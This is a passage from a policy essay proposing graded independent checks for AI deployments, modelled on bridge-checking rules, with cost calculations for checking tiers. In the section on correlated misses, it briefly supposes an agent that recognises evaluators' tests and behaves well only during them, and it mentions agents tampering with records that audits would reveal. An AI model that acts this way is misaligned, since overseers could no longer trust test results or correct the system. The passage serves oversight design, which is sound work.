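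Classifying individual actions would be more precise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into twelve classes, from reading a record to moving money or creating further agents. On this scale, an agent that works alone but can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. However, several agents can combine steps into an action that none of them could take alone. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also considers the details of a command, so two uses of the same tool can fall into different risk tiers, for example if one reads a few records and the other exports all of them. A reviewer could not examine thousands of such actions a day before they are carried out.

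The best unit for most purposes is therefore the deployment, meaning one version of a system with its tools, permissions, users and setting. The worst action or combination of actions it could take should determine its class. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, recommends counting everything an agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, not just what it is supposed to do. An agent that summarizes reports about a power network but holds a password for the switches would then belong in the same class as one that operates the network. Taking away the password would cost less than hiring an outside checker.

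Some dangers don't depend on any particular business use. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, releasing it is itself a deployment, and so is using it inside the company. The worst use that the developer cannot reliably prevent should determine the class.

### Four consequence classes for AI

Besides the kinds of harm in EN 1990, a regulator of AI needs to ask how far a fault can spread and whether anyone can stop it. Five criteria cover most of this:

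- how many people one fault could affect
- how badly it could affect them
- whether anyone could undo the harm
- how much time a person would have to intervene
- how many copies of the system share the fault.

Kalkar and colleagues list similar criteria for deciding which systems need an outside check, and add the use of sensitive data and people's ability to contest a decision. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for rating the actions of AI agents, distinguishes technical from practical reversibility. An employer can restore an applicant's deleted file, for instance, but may not be able to take back a job already given to someone else. The framework also includes the number of other systems that depend on the one the agent changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adds an agent's control over other agents as a criterion.

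A regulator could combine the five criteria in three steps. The first is to assign a class, from 1 to a maximum of 4, based on the harm to the worst-affected person: 1 (inconvenience), 2 (a loss the person can recover), 3 (lasting harm to health, livelihood or rights) or 4 (death). The second is to move up one class if a single fault could affect more than 10,000 people across all copies of the system. The third is to move up one class if nobody would have time to prevent the harm and nobody could undo it. The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, and regulators might choose different figures for hospitals and online shops.

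| Class | Example | Least independent checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool that summarizes documents for staff who also have the originals | The person who set it up |
| 2 | Agent that gives small refunds to a shop's customers | Another person |
| 3 | Filter that rejects job applicants at one employer | A separate team |
| 4 | Agent that switches lines in a power network | A separate organization |

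The third step concerns how much time the situation leaves, not whether the company has assigned a supervisor. A grid fault can spread in seconds, while an employer usually has days before it sends a rejection. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise rate the risk before counting any controls. They treat human review as a control that needs testing, because a supervisor who approves everything provides little protection.

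### Rules to carry over from bridges

Several parts of the British highway procedure would transfer well. The first is agreeing on the criteria before testing. The developer, the checker and an authority would record what the system is for, which failures count as serious, how to test for those failures and what result is acceptable. Suppose they agree that a hiring filter fails if it accepts equally qualified women at less than 90 percent of the rate for men. If the developer then measures 85 percent, it cannot lower the threshold to 80. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar plan, with a record of every later change. They would also have evaluators report planned tests separately from anything they explored afterward.

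The checker should also write its own tests and analyze the results without seeing the developer's, as National Highways requires for bridge calculations. If both use the same AI model to grade the answers, their analyses are not really separate.

A signed certificate should name the version, the permitted uses, the tests the checker performed and the important ones the checker left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI tools gather evidence for an audit, but would require the opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

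A novel AI system should be checked one tier higher, much as a small bridge that departs from the standards usually moves to a higher category. If the shop in the table lets its refund agent negotiate prices with customers, which few companies have experience with, a separate team should check the agent instead of one other person. A class 4 system already needs a check by an outside organization, so a novel one could need checks by two that use different methods. Canada's requirement for two independent reports at its highest level is a precedent.

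Approvals should also expire, but three years, the British limit for bridges, would be far too long for most AI systems. A year might be reasonable for class 3 and six months for class 4, with earlier re-approval after a new model version, new tools or wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, a certificate for an agent without internet access would lapse when someone connects it.

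The check should begin early enough to influence the design. *Checking regime for permanent building works* (Dundar, 2026) gives structural checkers separate tasks for the early, concept and detailed stages of a project. For an AI agent, the most useful question at the concept stage may be whether it needs permission to act at all.

### When is a higher tier worth its cost?

The classes are only a rough guide, and a simple cost model can test them. Let p be the chance that a system contains a serious error before the check, L the loss if nobody finds it, and r the share of such errors that a tier of checking misses. If a tier costs C, the expected total cost is

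C + p × L × r

Moving from tier 1 to a higher tier 2 lowers this total if

C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub> < p × L × (r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)

The higher tier is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the expected loss it prevents. The cost should include delay and the work of sorting out false alarms. The rule also assumes that somebody corrects the errors the checker finds.

Suppose a self-check misses 60 percent of serious errors, a check by another person misses 40 percent, and a check by a separate team misses 30 percent. If an outside organization then repeats the team's check, 20 percent of the errors get past both checks. The figure for another person is at the pessimistic end of the Australian survey of structural engineers, and the others are guesses. All the amounts in the next table are also invented.

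| | Text summarizer | Hiring filter | Power network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Loss if nobody finds it (L) | $20,000 | $5 million | $2 billion |
| p × L | $1,000 | $500,000 | $40 million |
| Another person: loss prevented | $200 | $100,000 | $8 million |
| Another person: extra cost | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Separate team: further loss prevented | $100 | $50,000 | $4 million |
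| Separate team: extra cost | $5,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Outside organization: further loss prevented | $100 | $50,000 | $4 million |
| Outside organization: extra cost | $20,000 | $150,000 | $2 million |
| Highest tier worth paying for | Self-check | Separate team | Outside organization |

The results agree with the classes. They also show how much better an outside organization has to be than a separate team. For the power network, it only needs to catch another 5 percent of all serious errors to be worth $2 million. For the hiring filter, it would need to catch another 30 percent, which is every error the separate team missed. These break-even figures are more useful than the assumed 10 percent because nobody has measured the advantage of an outside organization.

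The loss must include harm to everyone, not just the developer. If rejected applicants bear most of the $5 million and the developer expects to pay only $400,000, the developer's own p × L is $40,000. A check by another person would then save the developer $8,000 and cost $10,000, so the developer would stop at a self-check. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the tier.

### Copies and shared misses

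Suppose a vendor sells the same hiring filter to N employers. One fault in the shared model can harm applicants at all of them, but a single outside check covers that model. The check is worthwhile if

$150,000 < N × $50,000

which is true for more than three employers. With 40 employers, the check prevents an expected loss of $2 million for the same $150,000. The class changes too. If each employer has 2,000 applicants a year, one fault could affect 80,000 people, which moves the filter from class 3 to class 4. Each employer would still need a smaller check of its own settings, since a filter that works for nurses may work badly for truck drivers.

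Correlated misses have the opposite effect. The figure of 20 percent for the outside organization assumes that its misses partly overlap with the internal team's. If each misses 30 percent of the errors on its own, the joint-miss formula gives:

| Correlation between their misses | Errors both miss | Loss prevented, one employer's filter | Loss prevented, power network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | $105,000 | $8.4 million |
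| 0.5 | 19.5% | $52,500 | $4.2 million |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | $10,500 | $840,000 |

At a correlation of 0.9, even the outside check of the power network is no longer worth $2 million; the break-even correlation is about 0.76. Misses could overlap this much if both teams relied on the same simulator, or if the agent recognized both teams' tests and behaved well only during them. In that case the operator should look for a checker with a different method, such as one that studies records of ordinary operation, before giving up on a second check.

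The model in Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal leads to a similar conclusion. They calculated what share of the faults missed by an agent an audit would find and report, for the type of fault the audit handles worst. An outside firm whose AI tools came from the same model family as the agent would report 9 percent, while an in-house team with different technology would report 52 percent. In both cases the records would have revealed tampering. These percentages follow from assumed inputs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as detection rates for real audits.

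### No design code and no clear limit to the harm

Someone who checks a beam can apply accepted formulas and compare the answer with a design code. No comparable formula links how a large model is trained to what it will do on a power network. A bridge checker can also examine one connection at a time, but NIST, the US standards agency, points out in an outline for a testing standard that models and datasets are often hard to split into parts that people can easily evaluate.

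Part of the scheme works without a code, because an evaluator can still test whether a hiring filter meets an agreed limit, or whether an agent can reach a switch it should not control. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when no reliable method can answer a question, and to be able to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. If no method can show that an agent is safe enough to run a power network, making the check more independent doesn't help, and the operator has to limit what the agent can do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* takes this position on actions that could cause irreversible harm beyond what an institution can accept. It recommends that the agent lack permission to take them, or that they require separate authorization outside the agent's control.

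The size of the harm is also harder to estimate. A falling grandstand can hurt only the people in or near it, whereas people can connect a general-purpose AI system to tools its developer never considered. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by approving only specific uses with limited permissions, and can put a deployment in class 4 if nobody can set a credible limit to the harm. The cost rule doesn't require an exact estimate of the loss. In the power network example, the outside check is worthwhile for any loss above $1 billion.

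The rule is nearly useless for extreme and very unlikely harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the error that would cause it is one in a million, an outside check that catches another 10 percent of such errors prevents an expected loss of $100,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $10 million. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to choose between these figures, so governments have to decide how much caution they want.

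### Updates and delays

Engineers rarely redesign a bridge after it opens, but a developer may update an AI system every month. Twelve full outside checks of the power network agent would cost $24 million a year. If a minor update has only a 0.2 percent chance of introducing a serious error, and the loss and miss rates stay the same, an outside check of that update prevents an expected loss of $400,000, well below its $2 million cost. A check limited to what changed might cost $100,000, and would be worthwhile if it caught at least another 2.5 percent of the new errors.

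Regulators could therefore grade updates as well as systems. The authority would agree in advance which changes count as minor, and operators of class 4 systems would keep using the approved version until a new one passed. Small changes can add up to a dangerous one, as happened with the balconies in Maastricht, so a full check should follow a fixed number of updates, even if each was minor.

Delay adds to the cost of an outside check. The Canadian government suggests allowing one to three months for a review. If the power network agent would save its operator $500,000 a month, a three-month wait raises the cost of the check from $2 million to $3.5 million. That is still less than the $4 million in the first calculation, but with a five-month wait the check would cost $4.5 million, more than it saves. The operator can reduce the cost of delay by starting the check during development and by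 having a human approve each of the agent's actions until the check is finished. If an AI system would prevent deaths, the calculation should also include the deaths it would be expected to prevent during the delay.

### Scarce evaluators and secret models

There may not be enough competent outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Many of these evaluators know each other socially and think about AI risks in similar ways, so those with a separate employer may be less independent than they seem. Demand is also growing. Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028.

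The shortage strengthens the case for grading, because evaluators busy with text summarizers are not available to check power networks. Kalkar and colleagues would also approve evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that experts on classroom software don't automatically qualify to assess cyberattacks. Approved evaluators would sometimes receive disguised test cases. A central fund would collect fees from the companies and assign the evaluators, which would address the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed. Public staff could do some of the work, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of such staff.

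Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep information secret, because details of a model could help a competitor copy it or a criminal get around its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of the scope, result and limitations.

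These arrangements protect secrets but leave the public dependent on the oversight body. They also fail if the developer can decide what the evaluator sees. A neutral authority could settle disputes over access, and missing evidence should count against approval. If a company won't disclose which technology it uses, for example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the auditor may use the same technology, so they give the audit at most grade 1.

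### Developers who choose too low a class

A developer can avoid an outside check by describing a dangerous system as a harmless one. The scoring in the Canadian questionnaire can add to this problem, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where points help the project, but lenient for questions about risk, so a department could get a low impact level because it knew little about its own system.

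Good safeguards can also lower the score by 15 percent. A project with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53 percent, which is level III. After the deduction it scores 45 percent, which is level II.

Canada's partial remedy is to require reviewers to confirm the impact level first and to stop if the answers contain discrepancies that could change it. But a project wrongly placed in level I never gets a reviewer. Under the British highway rules, by contrast, the authority agrees to the category of every structure, including the smallest.

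A regulator could not do this for every AI tool in every office, but it could require the higher class whenever an answer is unknown and inspect a random sample of the systems in class 1. Suppose a country has 1,000 of them and an outside review of each classification costs $2,000, or $2 million in total. If just one turned out to be like the power network agent, giving it the full set of checks would cost another $2.6 million and prevent an expected loss of $16 million, more than the cost of the reviews and checks combined.

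### Should every system get an outside check?

Some of these problems are arguments against grading altogether. If developers misjudge the class, users find new purposes for a tool, and copies spread a fault to thousands of companies, the safest rule may be a strong outside check for everything.

The minimum audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers fits the cost rule because the cost of an outside check of a leading model is spread over a huge number of deployments, as with the hiring filter that 40 employers share. That doesn't mean every deployment needs its own outside check. Outside checks of 1,000 separate text summarizers, at $20,000 each, would cost $20 million. Even if they found every error that the self-checks had missed, they would prevent expected losses of only $600,000. A better combination is an outside check of the shared model, an outside check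 of the classifications, and graded checks of the deployments.

### Competence or independence?

A company can also put too much weight on independence. Suppose an internal team has checked a system and missed 30 percent of the serious errors. The company can then ask an expert colleague, who misses 20 percent but thinks much like the team, or an inexperienced outside firm, which misses 60 percent but works very differently. If the correlation with the team's misses is 0.5 for the colleague and 0.1 for the firm, the colleague is the better choice, because 15 percent of the errors get past both the team and the colleague, compared with 20 percent for the team and the firm.

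However, a checker also has to report what it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their model that an internal team reports 60 percent of the errors it finds, and that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90 percent. With those rates, about 21 percent of the errors remain in either case, because the internal team's greater skill offsets the outside firm's greater freedom to report.

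Stein and colleagues' comparison suggests that a checker's independence matters more when the stakes are high. When they are low, an efficient checker who already has the skills and access may be the best choice. Independence cannot replace skill, so an authority should require a minimum level of competence in every tier before it considers independence.

When the developer's staff are the only people who understand a new system well enough to analyze it, they could do the analysis while an outside organization decides what they examine, observes the tests and reports the results directly to the authority. For a class 4 system, this arrangement should be temporary and come with strict limits on what the system may do. A certificate from an outside firm that doesn't understand the system would be worse, because it would make people trust the system more without making it safer.
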